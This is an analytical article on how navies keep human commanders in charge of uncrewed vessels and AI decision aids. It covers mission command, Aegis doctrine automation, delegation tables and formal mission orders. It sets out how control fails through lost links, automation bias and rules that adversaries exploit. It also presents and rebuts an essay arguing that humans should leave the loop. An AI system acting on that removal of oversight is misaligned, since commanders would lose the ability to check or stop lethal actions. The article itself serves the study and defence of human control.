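# Military command and control with AI: how navies can keep human commanders in charge of autonomous forces

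## What command and control means, and what autonomous vessels change

Command and control is how a military force turns one officer's decisions into the actions of many ships, aircraft and people. It covers who may give which orders, how the orders travel, what reports come back and who answers for the outcome. Navies designed their current arrangements for crewed ships and for commanders advised by human staff. They are now adding uncrewed surface and underwater vessels, steered by a remote operator, their own software, or both, as well as AI programs that describe a situation and recommend what to do. In the foreword to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Maritime Power* (2026), the head of the Royal Navy sets the aim of a "hybrid navy" that combines crewed, uncrewed and autonomous craft. He draws on the example of Ukraine, which has confined a traditional naval power to its bases without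 having a traditional navy itself.

### Command, and control

Command and control are usually mentioned together, but the Australian Defence Force's *Command* (2024), a book of principles written mainly for mid-ranking officers, distinguishes between them. Command is the authority and responsibility that a designated officer holds over forces, with the duty to decide and to answer for the result. Its five elements are responsibility (others expect the officer to do the job to an accepted standard), authority (the lawful power to do it), accountability (the officer answers for what happened), decision-making and leadership. The first three are things a commander has, and the last two are things a commander does.

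An officer who delegates authority for a task remains accountable for the mission. The Australian Defence Force holds commanders to account for events on their watch "regardless of their personal knowledge, contribution or fault". The force's example is a 2017 US raid in Yemen that caused between four and twelve civilian casualties, and in which a serviceman died and an aircraft was lost. General Joseph Votel, who commanded all US forces in the region, told a Senate committee that he was responsible for the raid. Such accountability is a hard standard even when every subordinate is a person the commander can question afterwards.

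Control is narrower than command. It means directing and monitoring how forces carry out what command has decided. The commander sends orders, compares them with the feedback, and adjusts. The amount of control varies with the job. A submarine may hear from its headquarters rarely, while a landing under fire needs constant contact. Navies also divide this authority into grades. The U.S. Naval War College's *Maritime Staff Reference Guide* (2025) sets out the American usage, in which an officer with operational control can organise forces, assign their tasks and set their objectives. An officer with tactical control directs only the detailed movements needed for tasks that somebody else has assigned. A captain with only tactical control can therefore steer a vessel but cannot change its task.

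A command-and-control architecture consists of the people, procedures, information and links through which all this happens. *Command and Control in the Future* (Ellis, Lucas and colleagues, 2024), a RAND Europe paper for the UK Ministry of Defence, treats it as a "socio-technical" system, in which the organisation of people matters as much as the equipment. The standard example is the Battle of Britain in 1940. German radars were more capable than British ones, but the Royal Air Force gained its advantage through filter rooms, operations rooms and sector controllers, which sorted radar reports and got them to pilots in time to use.

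### From detailed orders to mission command

Forces differ in how much they let subordinates decide. Prescriptive command, which the British call directive command, is at the centralised end of the range. Commanders give detailed orders, and subordinates are to follow them exactly. Mission command is at the decentralised end. Commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and let them decide how to do it within set limits.

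Militaries favour mission command mostly because it is faster and still works when communications fail. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that under directive command, a force can respond to change only as fast as one person can think and communicate. But detailed orders are useful in some situations, for instance where a miscalculation could start a war, and good commanders mix the two approaches. Before the attack on Hamel in 1918, the Australian general John Monash let his subordinates overrule his preference for sending the tanks in first. Once they had settled the plan, he visited battalion commanders to check that each understood his part, and then allowed no departures from the plan.

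Mission command began in the Prussian army, which developed it after studying Napoleon's victories at Austerlitz and Jena. The German term is *Auftragstaktik*. Napoleon's corps marched too far apart for a commander on horseback to direct each of them. NATO commanders adopted the idea only in the 1970s. Some myths have grown up around its history, and the historian David Stahel, as reported by the Australian Army Research Centre, holds that it never had a "golden age". *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found considerable differences in how Western forces apply mission command, although most of them profess it.

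Sailors had their own reasons to work this way. Commodore Michael Clapp, who commanded the British amphibious ships at San Carlos Water in the Falklands in 1982, could not talk to his whole force. He recalled that he "wasn't in strict terms in control" but had made a plan and relied on his captains, who carried it out without prompting.

Such a force stays coordinated through the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose, method and desired end state that lets subordinates act without further orders. The Australian Defence Force tells commanders to write it personally, keep it to a few brief paragraphs and deliver it face to face where possible, so that people can ask what it means. Subordinates then explain it back in their own words so that the commander can check whether they understood. Intent also includes the risk a commander will accept, as in Admiral Chester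 Nimitz's guidance before the Battle of Midway in 1942. He told his subordinates to avoid exposing their ships to a superior enemy unless they had a good prospect of doing greater damage in return, and he left them to judge what counted as a good prospect.

Rules of engagement, by contrast, are orders stating when, where and against whom force may be used. A captain may be free to choose how to keep a speedboat away from a convoy but still not be allowed to fire until the speedboat shows hostile intent. Orders can also conflict with the commander's intent. In Bosnia in the 1990s, a Nordic battalion under Swedish command received orders that interfered with its task of protecting civilians, and its officers disregarded them for the sake of the mission. Admirers treat the episode as mission command at its best, but it also shows how hard mission command can be for subordinates, who have to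 notice when an order no longer serves its purpose.

### How a carrier strike group divides the work

A carrier and its escorts may face aircraft, ships and submarines in the same hour, and no single officer can fight all of them at once. The composite warfare structure therefore puts separate officers in charge of air defence, surface combat and other kinds of warfare, all under one task group commander. CNA, a US research organisation that works for the Navy, describes it as the Cold War framework for commanding naval forces, designed to react quickly and survive damage.

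In an American strike group, the captain of a cruiser has often run air defence because the ship's Aegis radar and combat system suit the work. The destroyer squadron's staff serves as sea combat commander, dealing with surface ships and submarines. Shafley, in *A New DESRON Staff*, thinks this role is too narrow and wants several staffs to be able to command dispersed groups of ships. The commander of the carrier's aircraft may take charge of strikes, as the U.S. Naval Institute (1989) recorded in the structure's earlier years. Each officer acts within delegated limits unless the senior officer objects, an arrangement called command by negation.

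Under this structure, different commanders can direct different parts of the same ship. A destroyer may answer to the air-defence commander for its missiles and to the sea combat commander for its sonar, while only one officer directs where it sails. The structure also separates warfare commanders, who may start an action on their own authority, from coordinators, who manage shared resources such as helicopters and act only on others' tasking. Both roles are meant for people, so a vessel whose software can begin a manoeuvre by itself fits neither very well.

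### Software that advises and weapons that fire

"Military AI" covers two kinds of system that raise different problems. A decision-support system describes a situation, ranks options or recommends an action for a human to accept or reject, and it may have no connection to a weapon. An autonomous weapon chooses its target and attacks it. No definition of an autonomous weapon is universally accepted, but Hepworth and colleagues find that the most cited one comes from a US Department of Defense directive, which defines it as a system that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Autonomy also varies by degree and by function, so a vessel may navigate entirely by its own software but be unable to fire a weapon.

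A second distinction is between systems with a human in the loop, which wait for human approval before acting, and systems with a human on the loop, which act unless a human stops them. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that many allied warships carry as a last defence against missiles, can work either way. In manual mode, it finds and tracks an incoming object, assesses it as a threat and recommends firing, but an operator fires the gun. In automatic mode, it goes through the same steps and opens fire by itself, though the crew can order it to hold. Somebody aboard still chooses to switch it to automatic, but after that the crew's control depends on whether they can intervene in the seconds available.

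### What changes when the subordinate is a machine

The decision window is the time between learning that a decision is needed and the moment when it can no longer change the outcome. If a ship detects a missile at 25 kilometres and the missile flies straight at it at 300 metres a second, the window is at most about 83 seconds. Software does not shorten that window, but it can produce ranked options and revise them with each new radar return, faster than an officer can check the reasons for any of them. Hepworth and colleagues argue that direct human control then cancels the advantage of fast machines. They reason from principle and an imagined scenario, without measurements, so they establish a tension between human control and machine speed but not how large it is.

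Distance also makes command harder, because an uncrewed vessel may be over the horizon, with a radio link that an enemy can jam. Navies have long commanded submarines that they could not always reach. The UK Ministry of Defence notes that submarines work largely under mission command and collect their messages when circumstances permit. But a submarine has a captain aboard who knows the commander's intent and can apply it to unforeseen situations. An uncrewed vessel that loses contact follows its lost-link behaviour, which its owners set in advance. Steering every vessel by remote control would depend on the same vulnerable links, and would limit how many vessels one commander could handle. The Australian Defence Force estimates that one person can effectively command between three and seven subordinate organisations, and generally fewer when directing each of them closely.

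The third difficulty is that a commander may hold authority over behaviour they do not understand. Human subordinates guard against this by briefing their orders back to the commander. The Australian Defence Force warns that when this fails, the commander imagines one battle while the subordinate fights another. Drawing on earlier work, Hepworth and colleagues set out which principles of mission command could apply to machines. Competence and the acceptance of risk could apply, while shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and initiative could apply only in some settings. Mutual trust could not apply, because a commander can gain confidence in a machine's behaviour but the machine cannot trust the commander.

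They nonetheless propose extending mission command to machines. Under their "meaningful human command", a system would act by itself within a human commander's intent. This would replace "meaningful human control", under which a person supervises the system and can step in. The proposed approach does not depend on an unbroken link, and they point out that a chain of human decisions always leads to a system's deployment. The proposal is weakest on mutual trust. Mission command lets a commander see less of what a subordinate does because the commander has good grounds for relying on that person. With a machine, those grounds have to come from something else, such as testing or tighter limits. The Australian Defence Force is more cautious. It says it is a mistake to replace a person capable of intuitive and creative judgement with a system that is not, and it wants standing procedures to catch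 machine errors and automation bias, the habit of following a machine's wrong advice.

### A frigate and two uncrewed vessels

Suppose a frigate is escorting a tanker through a strait at night, among fishing boats. The task group commander has given the frigate's captain tactical control of two uncrewed surface vessels. One, the scout, is unarmed and runs ahead with radar and cameras. The other, the picket, carries short-range missiles and keeps station on the tanker's exposed side. It may manoeuvre by itself but cannot fire without the captain's approval. The captain's intent is to bring the tanker through undamaged without harming the fishermen.

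At 02:10 the scout's radar picks up a fast boat five nautical miles from the tanker, closing at 30 knots. The captain judges that the boat could do harm from two miles, which leaves six minutes to act. A decision-support system aboard the frigate labels the contact a probable attack boat and recommends sending the picket to block its path. The captain agrees at 02:12. A minute later the link to the picket drops, and at 02:14 the frigate's radar shows the picket turning away from the boat.

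Nobody on the bridge knows why the picket is moving this way, because the possible causes look alike on radar. It may be giving way to a fishing boat, as the collision rules require, or it may have begun its lost-link behaviour and be heading for a rendezvous. It may also have a fault, or somebody may be interfering with it.

The captain's authority and accountability are the same as they were at 02:10, but the crew no longer understands the picket. Their trust in the machines also doesn't match how reliable each one is. The crew relied on the picket because it had kept station faultlessly through three weeks of exercises, but the link had been working in all of them. The captain accepted the label "probable attack boat", which the software had based on a camera image, although nobody aboard had ever seen it classify images in the dark. Now the officer of the watch wants to disregard all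 the machines, including the scout, whose radar track of the boat is correct.

If a crewed patrol boat had made the same turn, the captain could have called it on the radio. Even without a working radio, the captain would have known that the boat's commanding officer had heard the intent, briefed it back and presumably had a reason for turning. With the picket, the captain has no one to ask and only two minutes left.

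## Deciding which decisions stay with the commander

The captain in the strait spent two minutes approving a move that the picket could have reversed. Meanwhile, no one checked the label "probable attack boat", on which every later choice depended. Before sailing, nobody had worked out which decisions needed the captain. Sorting decisions this way is the first task in designing a command-and-control architecture. Policy gives little help. The US Department of Defense asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but leaves the sorting to designers and commanders.

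### Sorting the decisions

The designer first lists every decision the mission is likely to need, including routine ones and those that arise only when something breaks. Each entry should be a single choice. "Defend the tanker" is too broad because it combines identifying a boat, blocking it and shooting at it. The designer then sorts the entries by how much time there is to decide, how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a human can check the machine's answer in time.

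The window can often be calculated from speeds and distances. A ship that first sees a missile at 25 kilometres has 83 seconds before it hits if it flies at 300 metres a second, and about 28 if it flies at 900. The crew must act sooner than that, because their own weapon needs time to reach the missile. Suppose they must destroy it at least 5 kilometres away, with an interceptor that averages 900 metres a second. The slower missile reaches the 5-kilometre mark after 67 seconds and the interceptor takes about 6 to get there, so the crew must launch within 61 seconds. Against the faster missile, they have about 17.

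Re-tasking a patrol, by contrast, can leave a commander hours to decide. If an uncrewed vessel that cruises at 12 knots is needed in a new area 40 nautical miles away within eight hours, the passage takes three hours and twenty minutes. The commander then has four hours and forty minutes to decide.

Severity covers mistakes in both directions, such as firing on a fishing boat and failing to fire on an attack boat. Reversibility depends on what has already happened. A vessel that sets off the wrong way can turn round and lose some minutes, but a missile strike cannot be undone.

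Checking is the easiest of the four to get wrong, because a screen with an "approve" button looks like a check. A real check needs evidence from outside the machine, such as a second sensor, a radio call or a lookout with binoculars, and the crew must be able to get it in time to decide. The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes a commander who has ninety seconds to decide and must answer for AI target recommendations they did not make and cannot fully audit. Ninety seconds is long enough to look at another camera, but not to find out how the software reached its answer.

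*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the US advocacy group ARI, proposes that the law guarantee a minimum time for human decisions, on the grounds that an operator without at least a few seconds can end up approving whatever the system recommends. The proposal exempts time-critical defensive systems, so it would not apply to defence against an incoming missile. A few seconds is enough to read a recommendation, but reading it helps only if the operator has something to compare it with.

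As a rough guide, the commander approves each action if a person can check in time and a mistake would be grave or permanent. If a mistake would be easy to undo, a subordinate or a machine can go ahead unless somebody objects. If nobody can check in time, the commander has to decide beforehand by writing a rule, which is acceptable only if its conditions pick out the right cases. Lack of time alone doesn't justify handing a decision to a machine, so where no such rule exists, the force does without the action or finds a way to gain time, for instance by posting a sensor farther out.

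### Automating part of a decision

A navy can automate some parts of a decision and not others. In 2000 the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed a scheme that divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer sets the level of automation separately for each stage.

A ten-level scale of automation is easiest to follow when applied to the choice of action. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then informs the human. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

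On the frigate's picket, cameras and radar can gather information with almost no human help, and software can rank the contacts by threat. The system can only suggest a target, and the weapon fires only on the captain's order. *Issues Regarding the Future Application of Autonomous Systems to Command and Control* (Pilling, 2015), a review for Australia's defence science organisation, similarly divides weapon autonomy into two kinds. "Firing autonomy" lets a system open fire without a human, and "target selection autonomy" lets it pick its own targets. Pilling calls a system fully autonomous only if it has both.

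Parasuraman and his colleagues proposed judging each automation setting first by its effect on the operator, including workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill, and then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of its errors. Under their scheme, a navy can heavily automate the gathering and analysis of information and still leave the choice to a person. But the analysis can settle the choice in practice. Although the captain formally made every choice, few sensible options remained once the software had classified the contact as a probable attack boat.

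People can also put too much faith in the numbered levels. Sheridan himself said in 2000 that he was surprised by how seriously people had taken the level descriptions. Critics object that on a single scale, more automation always means less human control. But a captain who has carefully written the rules for an automatic mode may control the outcome better than one who approves suggestions in a hurry.

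*Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Frizell and Weir, 2024) adapts the six levels of automation used for self-driving cars, numbered 0 to 5, to the jobs aboard a warship. At level 2, the operator is in control and the automation does much of the work. At level 3, the automation is in control and the operator watches, ready to step in. The paper advises designers to avoid level 3, because people are poor at monitoring and automation tends to fail suddenly, in the hardest situations.

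For cars, Frizell and Weir accept level 4, in which the vehicle drives itself on certain roads and hands over at a boundary known in advance. On a warship they would avoid even that if possible. Battle damage can force a handover without warning, and the sailor who takes over may be out of practice, may have the job only as a secondary duty and will not have followed events up to that point. A navy can create this problem by accident when it automates two operators' jobs and leaves one sailor to monitor both. Frizell and Weir argue from cars and general knowledge of human attention, without trials at sea. Still, their point applies to the frigate's six minutes, because someone who needs three of them to work out what is going on has only three left to check anything.

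### Approval and command by negation

The system can prepare each action and carry it out only once a commander approves. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) traces automated functions in American air defence to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945. By the late 1950s, a network called SAGE was combining reports from radars around the United States into aircraft tracks and showing operators which defences could reach each aircraft. The operators then ordered the engagement.

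The commander, or somebody the commander has authorised, must be awake, informed and connected to approve each action. One captain can do this for one armed picket but would struggle with ten. If the link fails, the picket gets no approval and does not act, which is safe when the action is a missile launch but dangerous when it is a turn to avoid a collision.

Navies found that captains could not approve every decision, even when all their subordinates were human. Radar and guided weapons gave captains more information than they could absorb on the bridge and less time to use it, and no captain could stay informed around the clock. The Australian Army Journal article *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto* traces command by negation to this problem, between the Second World War and the 1950s. Under command by negation, a subordinate announces an intention in the presence of the officer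 who delegated the authority, such as in the same room or on the same radio circuit, and can take silence as approval.

The delegate aboard an American warship is usually the tactical action officer, who runs the operations room from which the crew fights. A Navy training text, *Detect to Engage Sequence*, puts the reader in that officer's place at two in the morning, responsible for the ship's weapons while the captain is elsewhere. Delegation became necessary in the Red Sea, where ballistic missiles left the crew of the destroyer USS Carney only seconds to respond. The ship's captain, Commander Jeremy Robertson, told reporters that he needed complete confidence in his tactical action officers, his watch teams and their systems, according to Task & Purpose.

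Captains delegate different decisions on different terms. For example, a warfare officer may answer a radio challenge from a foreign warship without asking, provided the captain hears about it straight afterwards. According to the Australian article, captains mostly delegate defensive or routine matters, in which the officer carries out responses planned in advance. They never delegate the firing of long-range strike weapons to a warfare officer.

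The arrangement depends on the senior officer hearing of a decision in time to object, and changes in custom can make that less likely. *Fighting Doctrine*, a set of US Navy training notes archived by FAS, records a slight change in the guidance to surface ships, from keeping superiors informed along the way to informing them of the results. A superior who hears only the result learns of the decision too late to stop it and can only correct later ones.

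The commander carries more of the burden when the subordinate is a machine. The warfare officer shares the captain's tactical understanding and can hesitate if something looks odd, but software will go ahead once its conditions are met. The commander therefore has to be listening and know enough to object. Silence also becomes ambiguous, because it may mean that the captain agrees, that the captain is busy or that the link is down. Designers should require confirmation that the message has arrived before software may treat silence as consent, and should use negation only for actions where the commander can accept one failure.

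### Pre-authorised rules: the Aegis precedent

A pre-authorised rule moves the human decision earlier. The best naval precedent is Aegis, the combat system that connects the radar and weapons of American cruisers and destroyers and of several allied ships. NAVSEA, the US Navy's ship-systems command, says Aegis is meant to compress the steps from detection to engagement into seconds. *Army of None* (Scharre, 2018), a book on autonomous weapons, describes how crews use the system, based on a visit to the Navy's Aegis training centre in Virginia and interviews with its commander, Captain Pete Galluch.

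A computer called Command and Decision controls the radar and weapons according to rules that the Navy calls doctrine statements. In the manual setting, a sailor carries out each engagement. Semi-Auto doctrine works out part of the firing solution but leaves the decision to fire with the operator. Auto SM automates more, but a human must still act before the missile launches. Only Auto-Special puts the human on the loop, with the system firing by itself at anything that meets its conditions. A captain can combine these settings, for example by using Auto SM for aircraft and Auto-Special for cruise missiles, which give less warning.

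The rules take months to prepare. Before a deployment, a board of the ship's officers and senior enlisted sailors studies the mission, the region and the likely threats, and drafts rules for the captain's approval. On arrival, the crew tests the rules against local traffic to see whether anything ordinary would trigger them. A physical key keeps the weapons disabled during the test, and no voltage can reach the missiles until somebody turns it to green. Crews also check how the rules overlap, and group those for a mass attack so that one button activates them all.

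Only the captain, or a tactical action officer whom the captain has authorised in writing, may activate doctrine. Galluch was comfortable sailing for months with no doctrine active, as long as it was tested and ready. Operators of the US Army's Patriot missile batteries, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, instead chose among a handful of modes whose rules other people had written years earlier. The officer who made the decision in the first shooting was a 22-year-old lieutenant who had just finished training.

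Scharre timed simulated shots. A manual engagement took under a minute, and Semi-Auto cut that by more than half. Auto-Special took only a few seconds, but an officer still kept a hand on the key and turned it back to red once the missile had launched. The crew also destroyed one missile in flight after an automatic launch. Based on these times, a crew with 61 seconds can launch manually at a single missile. With 17 seconds, a manual launch would probably come too late, and a Semi-Auto launch might too. The demonstrations overstate how well the crew would do in combat, though, because the sailors faced one target at a time and knew that it was coming and that it was hostile. Galluch argued for automation by describing a night with cruise missiles arriving from several directions, patrol boats to fight off, a helicopter to launch and a watch of ten or twelve people.

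When Scharre wrote, Aegis ships had gone nearly thirty years without another disaster like the one in 1988, when USS Vincennes shot down an airliner. In December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 during Houthi attacks on its carrier group. In *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (Ziezulewicz, 2025), Bradley Martin, a retired surface officer, said that nobody yet knew which systems or decisions had led to the shootdown. He added that ships had fought far more engagements in a year than in the previous fifty, and had handled most of them correctly.

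People who write pre-authorised rules have to foresee the situations the rules will meet, and peacetime tests can help only partly. Testers can disable the weapons and watch how the rules respond to normal traffic, but this does not reproduce a battle or an enemy who is looking for gaps in the rules. The Aegis key works because an officer sits beside it, but a command to stop an uncrewed picket vessel over the horizon has to travel over a link that an enemy may be jamming.

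### The frigate's delegation table

Suppose that in the strait the picket needs three minutes to get into position to block the boat, and the frigate's radar would first detect a low-flying missile at 25 kilometres. A table for that night might look like this.

| Decision | Decision window | Cost of a mistake | Can a human check in time? | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the scout to a new search area | Hours | Low; the scout can come back | Yes | Captain approves |
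| Steer clear of a fishing boat | Seconds to a few minutes | Collision, perhaps deaths; permanent | Rarely | Pre-authorised rule that follows the collision regulations |
| Label the fast boat a probable attack boat | Under 6 minutes | Severe if it leads to firing; correctable until then | Yes, by second camera, radio or lookout | Software proposes; an officer must confirm before any weapon relies on it |
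| Warn the boat by radio, light and siren | Under 6 minutes | Low | Yes | Command by negation |
| Move the picket to block the boat | About 3 minutes | Moderate; the tanker's side is open until the picket returns | Yes, on radar | Command by negation, with 30 seconds to object |
| Fire the picket's missile at the boat | Under 6 minutes | Dead fishermen or a burning tanker; permanent | Only with a second source of identification | Captain approves each shot; no link, no shot |
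| Fire the frigate's defences at an incoming missile | At most 83 seconds, or 28 for a fast one | Loss of the frigate or of a friendly aircraft; permanent | Barely for the slow one, not for the fast one | Pre-authorised rule that the captain switches on |
| Choose what the picket does if its link drops | None once the link has gone; days before sailing | Moderate to severe | Only before sailing | Pre-authorised rule, with weapons held |

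Under this table the picket would have set off at about 02:10:30. It would have had two and a half minutes with a working link instead of one minute, and the captain could have spent that time on the label. There is still a case for requiring approval for the blocking move. A robot boat closing fast at night might frighten an innocent crew into doing something foolish, and in tense waters the captain may not want software to start that encounter. The right choice can change with the circumstances, so a force would carry several versions of the table. Australian destroyers already give delegates more freedom as the ship brings its weapons to higher readiness.

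Whether to fire on the boat is the hardest decision on the list. If the link drops before the captain is sure, the picket can't fire its missiles and the tanker has to rely on the frigate. A rule allowing the picket to fire at anything within two miles that is doing 30 knots would let it defend the tanker without the link. But it would also allow the picket to fire on a smuggler, or a fisherman racing home with an injured man aboard. The captain accepts a weaker defence to avoid killing them.

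### The argument from speed

Some strategists think that all this sorting is futile, because war will soon move too fast for any human to take part. Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, an essay by a professor at the US Marine Corps War College, makes the case in an unusually blunt form. It has five steps:

1. AI will soon match people at every cognitive task, or at least at those that matter in war.
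2. When both sides use such systems, the cycle of observing, working out what is happening, deciding and acting will shrink to microseconds.
3. No human can follow events at that pace, so any human intervention slows the force down.
4. The first battles will be decisive, and the slower side will lose them.
5. Therefore a military that keeps humans in the loop, or even on it, will lose.

Others accept much of this argument but not its conclusion. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, discussed an earlier version under the name "hyperwar". They expected machines to speed up observation, analysis and action enormously, but thought that deciding would still take human judgement and experience. Scale AI, which sells AI to the military, says in *Agentic Warfare* that the force that best turns machine speed into faster decisions will have the advantage.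 Lacey thinks Scale AI's approach still leaves too much to people, because a force that pauses for human intervention will be shattered.

The step about AI's abilities can be accepted for the sake of argument, because nothing in the table depends on the software being poor. The step about microseconds is sound for some fighting. Lacey's imagined war opens with programs attacking and defending computer networks, and nobody could approve those moves one by one. At sea, however, much of the time is spent on movement. A boat at 30 knots needs six minutes to cover three nautical miles, however fast the computers are. In the table, only missile defence, collision avoidance and the response to a lost link leave too little time for a person to decide, and all three already run on pre-authorised rules. According to the Australian naval article, offensive actions rarely bring the time pressure that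 defensive ones do.

Some of the short decision times in Lacey's own evidence result from the number of targets instead of the speed of events. He cites reports that an Israeli system called Lavender identified targets so efficiently that commanders had 20 seconds to decide on each. That limit came from the backlog of recommendations, so more staff or fewer recommendations would have given commanders more time. He also credits AI with making possible more than 13,000 American strikes on Iran in 38 days. That averages about one every four minutes, a workload that staffs can divide among many officers.

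Lacey keeps a larger role for people than his slogan suggests. He wants humans to decide whether to start a war, because false alarms have brought the world close to nuclear war before, although he would let systems defend themselves without permission once an enemy attacks. He also wants staff officers to write out the commander's intent in advance, including moral limits, and expects it to run to tens of thousands of pages. A human would therefore still decide what the force is for and what it must not do, and would presumably answer for the result. In the terms used for navies, people would remain in command but would not control the opening battles.

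Whether that is good enough depends on how well people can exercise judgement in advance. Aegis shows that they can when the conditions are narrow. Few harmless objects share the speed, height and direction of a sea-skimming missile, and a captain can test a handful of doctrine statements against each other. An active-duty officer told Ziezulewicz that a missile out of Yemen was easy to recognise, whereas drones behaved like aeroplanes, which might be friendly or hostile. A rule for drones is therefore harder to write than a rule for missiles, even when both leave the same number of seconds to respond. This difficulty is also a weakness of "meaningful human command", which relies on intent stated in advance. Scharre warns that as rules multiply, their interactions quickly become impossible to work out. Nobody could test tens of thousands of pages of rules the way an Aegis crew tests its doctrine.

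People can also exercise judgement between engagements. Fabey reports in *US destroyer commanding officer touts reach-back support for Aegis operations* that USS Carney's captain credited technicians on shore with helping his crew adapt the Aegis system to the missiles and drones they were meeting. Each engagement may have lasted only seconds, but the deployment lasted nearly eight months, which left time for such changes. The Red Sea is the closest thing to a test of the argument so far, and American crews got through it with people still making decisions, although the Houthis were not a navy with AI of their own.

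### When the opponent sets the clock

Lacey's side can reasonably reply that the table assumes an enemy who approaches one boat at a time from five miles out. The opponent partly controls how long the captain has to decide. If the boat hides among the fishing fleet until it is three miles from the tanker, the captain has two minutes instead of six. If ten boats come at once from five miles, the captain has six minutes to identify them all, or 36 seconds for each. Scale AI reports that China's military is already moving towards this kind of warfare, and although the company profits from saying so, a planner could not safely assume the opposite. The Modern War Institute's *Modern War Journal* (2026), published at West Point, rightly warns that speed without judgement creates strategic risk, but that warning does not give a captain facing ten boats more time to decide.

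A commander can win back some of the time. At 30 knots, every extra nautical mile of warning adds two minutes, so moving the scout two miles farther out increases the time for each boat from 36 seconds to a minute. A second officer with authority to approve doubles that to two minutes. The captain can also keep the tanker away from the fishing grounds, or order all small craft to stay outside a marked zone, so that a boat's presence inside it gives the crew some evidence of its intent.

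If none of that is enough, the captain's remaining choice is to switch on prepared rules for automatic firing in a mass attack, as Aegis crews are ready to do when the watch can no longer keep up. Scharre points out that an opponent who finds a flaw in an automatic system can keep exploiting it until a human notices and fixes it. An enemy who learns that a crowd of fast boats will trigger automatic firing has a reason to send a crowd with civilians in it. The captain of the frigate might therefore prepare such rules for missiles but refuse to write them for boats, even knowing that some of the ten boats could get through.

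## Stating intent and limits that machines can follow

After the captain decides that the picket may block a boat, someone has to translate that decision into terms the picket's software can execute. A human subordinate would need only a sentence, such as "Get between that boat and the tanker, and don't hurt the fishermen." Software needs a number, a place or a defined term for nearly every word of that sentence, and whoever supplies these makes choices the captain never stated.

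### From a sentence to constraints

A complete order to a machine covers the purpose, task, area, time, permitted targets and forbidden actions, and when the machine should ask the commander or stop. Suppose the captain speaks the sentence at 02:12, after the frigate's radar has numbered the fast boat track 14. The boat was five nautical miles from the tanker at 02:10 and closing at 30 knots, so it will be two and a half miles away at 02:15. The picket can just reach that point in the three minutes left. An operator might fill in the order as follows.

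| Part of the order | What the captain means | What the picket executes | What drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Get the tanker through without harming the fishermen | A ranking: avoid collisions, then protect the tanker, then return to station | Why the boat matters, and so when blocking it would be pointless |
| Task | Keep the boat off the tanker | Hold a point between track 14 and the tanker, 2.5 nautical miles from the tanker | Other ways to keep it off, such as hailing or following it |
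| Area | Stay close and keep out of the nets | Stay within 3 nautical miles of the tanker and outside a zone on the chart | Nets drift, but the zone stays put |
| Time | Go now, and stay while there is a threat | Arrive by 02:15, leave at 02:45 | Any judgement of whether the threat has passed |
| Permitted targets | That boat only | Block track 14; fire at nothing without the captain's approval | Which boat the captain meant, if two radar tracks cross and swap numbers |
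| Forbidden actions | Don't hurt the fishermen | Stay 200 metres from every vessel | Other kinds of harm, such as swamping a small boat with the picket's wash |
| Conditions for asking | Call me if anything looks odd | Report if track 14 slows below 10 knots or a second fast boat appears | Every oddity that nobody listed |
| Conditions for stopping | Break off if he turns out to be harmless | Break off on the captain's order, or once track 14 is over 5 nautical miles from the tanker | Any sign of innocence other than distance |

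Better data would narrow some of these gaps by, for example, letting the operator redraw the forbidden zone as the nets drift. The order's purpose is harder to put into numbers. If the boat's skipper radios that he has an injured man aboard, the commander of a crewed patrol boat might escort him past the tanker. The picket would keep blocking him, because a radio call is not among its conditions for stopping. The operator could add a condition for each such case, but every addition makes the order take longer to check and covers only a situation that somebody thought of.

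The limits can also conflict. The 200-metre rule applies to every vessel, including track 14, so if that boat keeps coming, the picket has to move out of its way. The operator could exempt track 14, but if the radar then swaps two tracks, the exemption passes to a fishing boat.

### The Naval Postgraduate School's mission orders

Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School, the US Navy's graduate university in California, have worked on this translation for about three decades. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020), a report funded by the missile maker Raytheon, traces their method to the school's underwater vehicles. In the 1990s one of these, Phoenix, ran a program meant to reason like a submarine commander. It worked at sea, but the team concluded that nobody could, in general, prove such reasoning correct for a given mission. For the next vehicle, Aries,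 they used simpler logic with a finite number of outcomes and checked every one.

In the current version, a mission is a chain of goals. Each goal ends in success, failure or an exception, and the mission order sets out in advance what the vehicle does next in each case. Exceptions include an actual or impending breach of an ethical constraint. People write these constraints, which may be safe zones, periods when a permission applies, or a requirement for human approval before lethal force. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems using Formal Mission Ontologies for Undersea Warfare* (Brutzman, 2020) gives an example in which an underwater vehicle searches area A and, if the search succeeds, takes samples there. Either way, it then searches area B, makes a rendezvous in area C and goes to its recovery position.

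The sample uses a fixed vocabulary of twelve goal types, including attack, jam, patrol, search and reposition. None means "block" or "escort". The captain's order would have to become "reposition" to the blocking point, "patrol" there, and "reposition" back to station, which omits the intent to block someone's way. Brutzman expects to add more types. The small vocabulary lets the crew check an order completely. Three goals with three possible endings each give at most 27 sequences, provided none loops back, and a computer can run them all quickly.

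An officer also has to approve the order. Brutzman and colleagues propose that the officer should be able to say that they understand the mission and that their team could carry it out themselves. If the officer can't follow the order well enough to say this, it is considered badly defined and sent back for clarification.

### What the formal check proves

The check starts by breaking the order into small statements, such as "this mission starts with goal 1". A reasoning program then compares these statements with general rules, for example that a mission must start with exactly one goal and that only items classed as constraints may limit it. An order that passes uses terms with agreed meanings, has the required parts and contains no statements that contradict one another under the rules. The check brings drafting mistakes to light before the vehicle acts on them.

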